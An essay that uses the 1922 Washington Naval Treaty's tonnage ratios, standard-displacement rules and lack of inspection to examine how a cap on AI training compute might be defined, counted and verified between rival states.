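# Capping AI training compute without inspectors: what the Washington Naval Treaty's tonnage ratios imply

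## The 1922 treaty and the proposal to cap training compute

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit the size of their battle fleets. The treaty fixed the total tonnage of their largest warships in set proportions, 5:5:3 for the three biggest navies, and gave no signatory the right to inspect another's dockyards or ships. Under a compute cap, rival states or companies would similarly agree to an upper limit on the computation they use to train AI models. No such agreement exists. A government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres, so the naval treaty is worth examining as a precedent. It stayed in force for thirteen years among powers that distrusted one another, and each had to judge the others' compliance from declared figures and whatever it could find out for itself.

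### The conference and the treaty

Britain still had the strongest navy in 1918, but the United States and Japan, whose economies the war had hurt far less, kept building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) after the armistice. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, describe considerable British concern about both countries. President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 shipbuilding proposal would have added more than fifty first-line vessels to the American fleet, enough to surpass the Royal Navy.

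Few of the governments involved wanted to pay for such a race. France and Italy had war damage to repair, Japan had chronic economic difficulties, and the United States had gone from a wartime boom into a deep recession. Voters in the democracies also tended to blame the arms races before 1914 for the First World War. Warren Harding won the presidency in 1920 promising a "return to normalcy". His Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, convened a naval conference that opened in Washington on 12 November 1921.

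Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, gives the figures for Hughes's opening offer in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The United States would scrap 15 ships under construction and 15 older ones, 846,000 tons in all, if Britain scrapped 583,000 tons (four ships under construction and 19 older) and Japan 449,000 tons (eight projected ships, seven under construction and ten older). The final bargain was close to this, with the Americans giving up 771,000 tons, the British 591,000 and the Japanese 415,000. The United States, the country best placed to win the naval race, had thus offered the largest cut, though half the ships it offered to scrap were unfinished.

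The treaty limited capital ships and aircraft carriers. For future construction, the negotiators defined a capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. An annex listed by name the capital ships each power could keep, and the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to dispose of nearly all their others, whether finished or under construction. New capital ships could only replace old ones, and none could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Each navy's total replacement tonnage was also capped, at limits ranging from 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain down to 175,000 each for France and Italy. Apart from a few listed exceptions, no power could lay down a new capital ship for ten years. Aircraft carriers, then still experimental, had a separate total for each navy and their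 own limits on size and guns.

The treaty capped total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers, so navies could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked. Each of these ships could not exceed 10,000 tons or, if newly laid down, carry a gun above 8 inches. Krepon holds that the treaty merely redirected the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and calls the ten-year holiday in battleship building a fiction. That seems too strong, since most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships and saved money, as their politicians had wanted. He is right about the redirection, though. Somogyi and Blanton point to a similar effect on carriers. Navies had used most of their battleship allowance but almost none of their carrier allowance, so they converted half-built battleship and battlecruiser hulls into carriers. A conference at Geneva in 1927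 failed to limit the smaller ships, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended limits to cruisers and destroyers.

Japan accepted the lower ratio with bitter reluctance, but it got limits on Pacific bases in return. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on listed Pacific islands. Krepon quotes the diplomatic historian Arthur Tiedemann, who judged that Japan's inferiority in capital ships and carriers made a Japanese invasion of the eastern Pacific unlikely, while the pledge on bases made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult.

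The treaty's full text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It had no inspection clause, no body to verify compliance and no procedure for judging whether a party had broken its obligations. It did require the parties to exchange information. Each power had to tell the others promptly which capital ships and carriers it meant to replace, when it authorised, laid down and completed the new ships, and what their displacement and principal dimensions were. A statement that one party owes the others about its holdings or plans is called a declaration. The treaty also set detailed rules for scrapping ships, but gave foreign officers no right to watch. A navy had to make a condemned ship unfit for war within six months, by removing or destroying its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other listed parts, and finish scrapping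 it within eighteen.

A power that doubted another's declaration had no right to enter and check, so it had to rely on outside observation, using sources such as open publications, naval attachés (officers posted to embassies) and intercepted messages. The alternative is on-site inspection, in which visitors have an agreed right to enter and check. The parties to a compute cap would face the same choice, but could also use satellites for outside observation.

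The treaty's remedies were as weak as its verification. If a power thought that a "change of circumstances" had materially affected its naval security, it could call the others to a conference. If it went to war, it could suspend most of its obligations after giving notice. Otherwise it could only give two years' notice of termination, which would end the treaty for all five parties, but no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934.

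### Training compute and the case for limiting it

A current frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The work runs on AI chips, specialised processors such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs, which developers install by the thousand in data centres.

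The total compute for one training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. To use ten times as much compute in the same 100 days, the developer needs 100,000 such chips, chips that are ten times faster, or some mix of the two.

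This arithmetic is the first reason to limit compute. Training a model also takes data, code and ideas, but these fit on a disk or in somebody's head. Large amounts of compute require hardware that only a few firms can make, in buildings with a heavy supply of electricity, so a training cluster, like a battleship, is harder to hide.

The second reason is that compute has tracked capability. Over the past decade, developers have obtained stronger models in large part by training them with more operations, so a limit on operations also roughly limits what the models can do. Displacement stood in for a ship's fighting power in much the same way. The link between compute and capability is loose, and it weakens each year through algorithmic progress, as better methods yield the same capability from less training compute. AI systems' growing ability to build their successors may weaken it further.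 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dates a drastic acceleration in AI to the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to this ability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If he is right, a good part of the progress comes from computation used to run existing models as researchers, which a cap on training compute alone would not count.

A cap could apply to each training run or to all the training a party does in a year. The naval negotiators did both, setting a maximum for each ship and a total for each fleet. With only a per-run limit, a party could still conduct a great many runs, and with only an annual total, it could still conduct one enormous run.

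The signatories at Washington owned the ships they were limiting. Today the main rival states are the United States and China, but the chips that matter belong largely to companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic on the American side. These companies compete with one another as fiercely as the states do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A government that accepted a cap would have to bind its own companies by law, and it could send auditors to check them. The two governments would still have to judge each other without a right of entry, as the signatories did in 1922.

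### Where proposals stood in late 2026

The most widely signed demand of the year was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the position of the naval powers in 1921. They added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter doesn't specify a compute cap or any other unit of limitation.

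In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more definite proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would have the US government ration how companies use the compute they have. A company might have to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to serving outside customers, for example, and a minimum of perhaps 25 per cent to safety work whose code and results it publishes. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. These rules would limit how companies use compute, so a company could keep buying chips without breaking them.

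Lifland and colleagues would enforce the compute shares through third-party auditors with extensive access inside the companies, which is the sharpest contrast with the naval treaty. An American regulator could order such access at home. China would have to consent to it for its own companies, and the United States would have to consent to similar access by auditors who satisfied China. A cap on total compute is cruder, but a foreign government could more easily estimate the quantity of hardware from outside than learn what the hardware is doing.

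Amodei's September essay called for slower capability gains, to be pursued in three steps. First, companies would give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately, but described international coordination only as something to attempt as far as possible. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves, and again rejected a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable. According to Lotz, Anthropic's own first measures are a delay of at least six weeks in starting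 to train its next model and an experimental 14-day wait before it applies a new frontier model to research on more capable ones. Neither measure caps the compute used to train a model.

A company's general call for restraint is a poor guide to the terms it will accept. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) examined a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in the autumn. Hashim found the draft much weaker than a rival bill already in Congress and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now.

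Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it at the start of December, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a structure common to the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the last of which is still a discussion draft. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These powers depend on what a model can do. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September instead covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary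 Super Intelligence Accord*).

There is even less between the United States and China. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not limit how much compute either side may use for training. Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two countries have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in the November essay. A hotline could one day carry declarations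 about training compute, but there is currently no limit on it.

The two leaders took different public positions on AI at a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

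As of early December 2026, no government has accepted a cap on training compute. European Union law uses a count of training operations to decide which models carry extra duties, but developers that meet those duties may train models of any size. The nearest thing to a limit between the rivals is the United States' restriction on China's access to AI chips. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, and in the same week the Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. No government has made an offer about its own chips comparable to the one Hughes made when he opened the Washington conference by proposing to scrap American ships.

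## What is counted: tons of displacement and training operations

The Washington treaty set most of its limits in tons, but a warship's weight depends on what it is carrying. Displacement is the weight of the water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. A battleship that leaves port with full fuel tanks may weigh thousands of tons more than when it returns. The five powers had to agree on what a ship would be carrying when weighed before they could apply a tonnage ratio.

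### Standard displacement

The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States calls this condition standard displacement. It includes the finished ship with its engines and full crew, all its guns and ammunition, and the provisions, drinking water and stores it would carry in war. It excludes fuel and reserve feed water, which is spare water for a steamship's boilers. A ton is 2,240 pounds, so figures in metric tons needed converting.

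The treaty counted a ship's standard displacement, its weight with a full crew and magazines but without fuel or reserve feed water. No ship ever went to sea in that condition, but the rule was the same for everyone. The obvious alternative was to weigh every ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel and supplies on board. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a blog post on naval history, the American delegates objected because their ships had to operate across the Pacific and needed much longer range than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour for range. Leaving fuel out reduced this handicap but did not remove it, presumably because the larger hull needed to hold the fuel still counted. The same reasoning applies to reserve feed water, since a longer voyage uses more of it.

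The common measure of tonnage applied only to new ships. Ships already complete in 1922 kept the tonnage their own navies had given them. The treaty gives no reason, but re-rating the seventy ships on the lists would have meant many arguments over equipment and stores, and the negotiators may have wanted to avoid them. As a result, the lists mix several units. The British *Hood* appears at 41,200 tons, the American *Maryland* at 32,600 and the Japanese *Mutsu* at 33,800. The powers would have had fleets measured in a common unit only after replacing all the old ships.

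### Designing to the definition

Naval architects used the treaty's limits as design targets. The negotiators took the ceiling for smaller warships, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, from the British *Hawkins* class. Navies soon made that maximum the standard size for new cruisers.

Navies also used the treaty's exemptions, one of which let them add up to 3,000 tons to a retained capital ship or carrier to protect it against aircraft and submarines. The extra weight could go into bulges, compartments along the hull that absorb a torpedo's explosion, or into deck armour against bombs. According to Naval Gazing, thicker decks also helped in long-range gun duels, which the delegates seem not to have realised.

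The United States stretched this allowance furthest with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two carriers converted from unfinished battlecruisers. The treaty let each power build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but American designers could not fit an effective conversion within that limit. The government held that the 3,000-ton allowance also applied to these ships. For nearly their whole careers, the navy listed each at 33,000 tons, with an asterisk, though each displaced 36,000. This reading was strained, since the clause covers the reconstruction of "retained" ships and neither carrier was yet complete. Under it, the pair counted as 66,000 tons rather than 72,000 toward the American carrier limit of 135,000.

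Another loophole involved liquids. In the comments on the Naval Gazing post, its author, "bean", mentions the trick of keeping a ship's torpedo-defence compartments dry most of the time so that the liquid meant to fill them did not count towards its weight. None of this required lying about displacement, though some navies later declared false figures. Where the treaty's text was unclear, countries could come to adopt the looser reading. The United States at first held that the ban on altering main guns forbade raising their elevation to gain range, but Britain disagreed, and the Americans later adopted the British view.

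### Counting operations

For one training run, the total number of operations is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the peak number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that peak it actually achieves (its utilisation), and t is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with different letters, in its guidelines for developers.

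A developer that runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) uses 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even an outsider who knew the chips and the dates exactly would have to guess the utilisation. At 30 per cent the total would be 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50 per cent it would be 3.9 × 10^26.

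A developer can also estimate training compute, C, from the size of the model and its training data. For many language models C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it trains on. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The formula does not suit every design, and *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the Commission, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and calls for standard methods.

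Two existing laws use such totals to trigger duties without capping the size of a training run. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, though its developer may contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

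The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an actual cap in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It cites the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. The table shows how soon the cluster in the example would cross each threshold.

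| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Consequence of crossing it | Time for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitored runs | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 4 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, further training of existing models | 10^23 | Prohibition | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, all training runs | 10^24 | Prohibition | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | 3 days |
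| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties for frontier developers | 29 days |

Proposals for international agreements vary just as widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and the four that give figures would ban training runs outright starting at thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Legal thresholds also become outdated. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. California's law requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

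### What a definition of training compute must settle

Number precision can change the operation count on the same hardware. Chips handle numbers in formats of different lengths, commonly 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the length typically lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second. If the example run used a 16-bit format, the same chips could do about 6 × 10^26 operations in 8 bits over the same 90 days. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, so switching to integer arithmetic doesn't exempt a run from the count.

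If all operations count equally, a developer close to a cap would still do better with longer number formats, because each operation would be more precise but count the same. Scher and colleagues address this by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If equivalence follows the number of bits, 6 × 10^23 operations in 32 bits count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the draft's main limit. The same number in 8 bits counts as 6 × 10^23, because the actual number is higher than the 16-bit equivalent.

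Reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Much of the computation can go into making and grading attempts, so a rule that counted only the adjustments would miss it. The Commission's general rule for the largest models counts all compute that contributes to their capabilities, but it exempts compute used to train auxiliary models such as graders. The Commission does not say whether running a grader counts. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report that follows the Commission's method, includes the compute from 32 chips that ran a grading model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning.

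Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has generated. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used for all 100. If the data are publicly accessible, however, none of that compute counts, because it may be impossible to tell them from other public data. Under a binding cap this would be a serious loophole, since a developer could use a large amount of compute to generate data, publish them and train on them without counting that compute. The guidelines also exclude the compute that went into a parent model when a developer uses distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. This exclusion could be acceptable under a cap if the parent model was trained within the cap, but models from before the agreement could pass on abilities that took far more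 compute to develop than the cap allows.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can be counted as part of the original run or separately. California adds it to the original total, along with reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, mainly for models that exist before the agreement begins. They count between 50 and 100 models already above 10^24 in mid-2025, many with freely available parameters, and conclude that governments could not prevent their use but could prevent large modifications. The naval treaty similarly let navies keep old battleships but restricted what they could add to them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, so an ordinary fine-tune of a 10^25 model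 would fit under the 10^23 limit. The limit applies to each run, so a developer might also perform several in succession, although any above 10^22 would need approval.

Rules differ on whether failed runs count. The Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data because it says they improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording will not fit well once AI systems conduct the experiments and draw the lessons. California's law, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, covers any developer that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so it can apply before the model is finished. The MIRI draft covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including large searches for good training settings, whether or not the run succeeds. Exempting failures would do little harm under a limit per run, but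 under a limit on a party's total it would encourage parties to describe surplus runs as failures.

The laws and the MIRI draft all set their thresholds for a single model or run. A cap on each party's annual total, like the treaty's limits on fleet totals, would settle several of these disputes. It would no longer matter whether fine-tuning belongs to the original run, or whether two runs are really one, because every training operation would count toward the same total. But the parties would have to account for far more activity, including thousands of small runs that they can ignore under a per-run threshold.

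### A ship persists and a run does not

A battleship is a stock, something that can be counted at a given moment. Under the treaty, capital ships were expected to serve for about twenty years before replacement, so an observer who missed a launch had many later chances to see the ship. Training compute is a flow, an amount of activity over a period. Once the run is over, the chips are free for other work, and the run leaves behind a file of parameters that fits on a few disks. Even an observer who has the file can learn little from it about how much computation went into it. A developer who trains the same model on ten times as many tokens uses ten times the compute, by the formula 6 × P × D, but ends with a file of the same size.

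A rival that did not notice the run at the time would therefore need the developer's records, which may be poor. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that companies do not necessarily track exactly how much compute they use in training.

The chips most resemble a fleet because they persist, and their number and speed limit how many operations a party can run in a year. A party with only the 100,000 chips in the example could run at most about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year, even at full utilisation. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* therefore add a ban on clusters above a certain speed, one at 10^19 operations per second and the other at 10^20. The example cluster's peak speed of 10^20 is ten times the first limit and equal to the second.

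Scher and colleagues use the same link for small clusters, limiting hardware so that a forbidden run would be impractically slow. Their draft would leave chips unmonitored only in groups with no more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working in 8 bits at 50 per cent utilisation, a group of that size needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

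For larger clusters, a limit on hardware is too loose to reveal a breach, because the same chips may be serving customers or training a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a remedy called "compute accounting". A data centre would keep a register of what its chips do, inspectors would check it, and the operator would then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

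Even a small unexplained share of a cluster's chip-hours could hide a large training run. The example cluster has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the register accounted for 90 per cent of them, the rest, at 40 per cent utilisation, would be enough for a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent. Such checks need access and cooperation that no power granted in 1922. The naval treaty limited a stock, so it is a more direct precedent for limiting chips than for limiting training operations.

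### The objection to counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any such limit. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap verification logic" of arms control to AI. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the industrial inputs to it, such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, and neither use would show up in an inventory that an inspector could check. According to a closing note, Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

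AI chips do differ from battleships. Nobody used a battleship for commerce, and the treaty could leave merchant ships almost alone, banning peacetime preparations to arm them except for stiffening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. A cap on AI chips would affect hospitals and banks as well as armies. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they add that neither chip time nor the other inputs are amenable to inspections or ceilings. They themselves recommend strict American export controls on chips, cloud access and manufacturing tools, which amount to a ceiling on China's hardware and depend on knowing where chips go. They can fairly answer that export controls do not need the rival's consent, but that is an argument about whom to trust, not about whether compute can be counted.

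Supporters of a cap mostly concede that compute is a stand-in for what they care about. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Displacement was also a loose measure of fighting power, as the decks that stopped both bombs and shells show.

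This reply answers the point about general purposes, because a limit on training restrains how capable a new model becomes whatever its owner wants it for. No inspector has to check whether a model is writing legal briefs or phishing emails. The limit does not restrain the use of existing models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every current threshold regime bases its duties on training compute and none on inference, the running of a finished model. It concludes that thresholds are useful only for identifying models that may need closer attention.

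The reply also depends on compute remaining a good proxy for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker's judgement that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds likely to fail. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds work only if advanced models still need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are still harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading one run across many small clusters, even if the total number of operations stayed the same. Growing capability per operation threatens the second, and counting operations would not reveal the change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would therefore keep compute as the trigger but use tests of models' abilities to adjust the threshold over time.

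## How the shares were fixed and how exact the measuring must be

Once the five powers had agreed on a unit, they set each navy's share. Dividing the capital-ship limits in the table below by 105,000 gives the tonnage ratio, 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The carrier limits kept the 5:5:3 ratio for the three largest navies but gave France and Italy proportionally more, at 60,000 tons each against 135,000 for the United States, or about 2.2 to 5.

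The totals limited only replacement tonnage. The ships that each navy could keep in the meantime, listed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, did not match these proportions in 1922. The figures in brackets are scaled so that the American total is 5.

| Power | Replacement limit (tons) | Ships first retained | After the permitted new ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 (5.00) | 500,650 (5.00) | 525,850 (5.00) |
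| British Empire | 525,000 (5.00) | 580,450 (5.80) | 558,950 (5.31) |
| Japan | 315,000 (3.00) | 301,320 (3.01) | 301,320 (2.87) |
| France | 175,000 (1.67) | 221,170 (2.21) | 221,170 (2.10) |
| Italy | 175,000 (1.67) | 182,800 (1.83) | 182,800 (1.74) |

The last column allows for two battleships that the United States could finish and two that Britain could build, in return for scrapping older ones. Britain began with 16 per cent more tonnage than the United States, and France with 26 per cent more than its eventual limit. Japan's share of the American total fell from 0.60 to 0.57 once the two American ships were complete. The governments could accept these mismatches because battleships retire on a known schedule, and the fleets would reach the agreed proportions as the old ships left service.

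A compute cap could also let old chips wear out, but the starting stock would matter much less. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70 per cent of capacity is less than a year old. A list of the chips each side owned at signing would soon cover only a small part of what either could have bought.

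### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

Hughes wanted to set the shares by existing strength. According to Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, Hughes thought demands would escalate without end if each government argued from its own security needs. The US Navy's General Board, an advisory body of senior officers, had argued that way, wanting twice Japan's tonnage to offset Japan's geographic advantage. Hughes instead proposed to "stop now", which produced a ratio of 10:10:6, roughly the proportions before the cuts.

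The Japanese delegation asked for 10:7. Ferris (2015) writes in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* that naval officers on both sides believed the difference would shape, and might decide, whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war. Markle infers from the telegrams that the figure came from the delegates in Washington, not from Tokyo. Markle may be reading too much into them, since telegrams cannot show what the delegates had settled with their government before leaving home.

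Hughes could read many of these telegrams. The Black Chamber, an American code-breaking unit led by Herbert Yardley and funded by the State and War Departments, had broken Japan's diplomatic codes. Its translations reached Hughes between a day and two weeks after interception. On 28 November the unit intercepted instructions from Tokyo setting out how far its delegates could retreat. They were to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain and seek 10:7, then fall back to 10:6.5. If that failed too, they could accept 10:6 if Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu* in place of the older *Settsu* and the powers reduced Pacific fortifications or left them as they were. Tokyo hoped to avoid Hughes's original proposal of 10:6 without these concessions.

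Neither historian credits the code-breakers with the ratio. Markle concludes that the telegrams mostly confirmed a plan Hughes already had. The American ambassador in Tokyo was also telling Hughes that there was no reason to make great concessions. Ferris adds that 5:5:3 might have emerged anyway, because the United States and Britain both demanded it, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's breaking point without seeing the telegrams.

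The issue of Pacific fortifications settled the dispute over Japan's ratio. On 1 December Baron Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister and chief delegate, told his British counterpart, Arthur Balfour, that rumours of heavy American spending on Guam and the Philippines had alarmed the Japanese public. Balfour asked whether an understanding on Pacific defences would help to explain a lower ratio at home, and Katō said it would. In a telegram the same day, Katō warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a building race would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was resisting.

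Hughes gave up little in return. Two senators in the American delegation had already said that Congress would never fund the navy's building and fortification plans. By the middle of December Tokyo had dropped its demand for 10:7, and Hughes had agreed to freeze the bases as long as the freeze did not cover Hawaii. The final clause covered Guam, the Philippines, the Aleutians and Hong Kong, as well as Formosa, the Kuriles and other Japanese islands. It banned building new bases, enlarging dockyards and strengthening coastal defences there, but allowed the powers to repair worn-out equipment. Britain's freeze applied only east of 110 degrees longitude, so it did not cover Singapore.

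Ferris thinks Japan did better out of the treaty than either of its rivals, since it scrapped far fewer ships and would have fallen well behind in an open race. The United States then neglected to build what the treaty allowed, and by Ferris's account the real ratio of Britain to the United States to Japan became almost "5-4-3". At 5-4-3, Japan's ratio to the United States would be 0.75, higher than the 0.70 it had asked for.

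Many Japanese officers disagreed. *Naval Factions*, a post on the blog Friar Musings, describes how the ratio split the navy. The treaty faction, which followed Katō Tomosaburō, held that Japan could not outbuild the United States and should not try. The fleet faction, led by Katō Kanji, regarded the ratio as a national humiliation. Katō Kanji had been the delegation's chief naval aide and had exchanged telegrams with opponents of the treaty during the conference. Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and the next year an American immigration law that shut out the Japanese seemed to many to prove the fleet faction right. By the 1930s the treaty faction had lost its influence, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934.

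Japan renewed its demand for 70 per cent long before that, asking for 5:5:3.5 in smaller warships at Geneva in 1927 and again at London in 1930. Ferris's account of the London talks shows how a ratio ties each party's total to the others'. Britain would accept 18 American heavy cruisers, 15 British and 12 Japanese. If the Americans insisted on more than 18, Japan would ask for more than 12, Britain would then need more than 15, and the conference might collapse.

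### How large an error a ratio can bear

If Japan had secretly built 10 per cent more than its limit, it would have had 346,500 tons, or 0.66 of the American limit instead of 0.60. To reach the 0.70 it had wanted, it would have needed 367,500 tons, nearly 17 per cent over its limit. The extra 52,500 tons equal one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size, 35,000 tons. One hidden battleship of that size would have brought Japan only to 0.67. The other powers could therefore tolerate fairly large errors about the weight of each ship, provided that they counted the ships correctly.

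Suppose two states agree to divide compute 5:3, and each can estimate the other's holdings only to within a factor of two. If the larger state estimates the smaller's holdings at 3, the true figure may be anywhere from 1.5 to 6. At 6, the ratio would be 5:6, and the state that accepted the smaller share would be ahead. The smaller state has the same difficulty, since an estimate of 5 may mean anything from 2.5 to 10. Each government at least knows its own total, but a neutral body that had to estimate both could be wrong about the ratio by a factor of four.

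A ratio is meaningful only if an observer can tell one share from another. If estimates may be wrong by a factor of *f* in either direction, *f* must be less than the larger share divided by the smaller. Confirming that a party allowed 3 has not reached 5 requires *f* to be below 5/3, or about 1.67, and confirming that a party allowed 0.60 has not reached 0.70 requires it to be below about 1.17.

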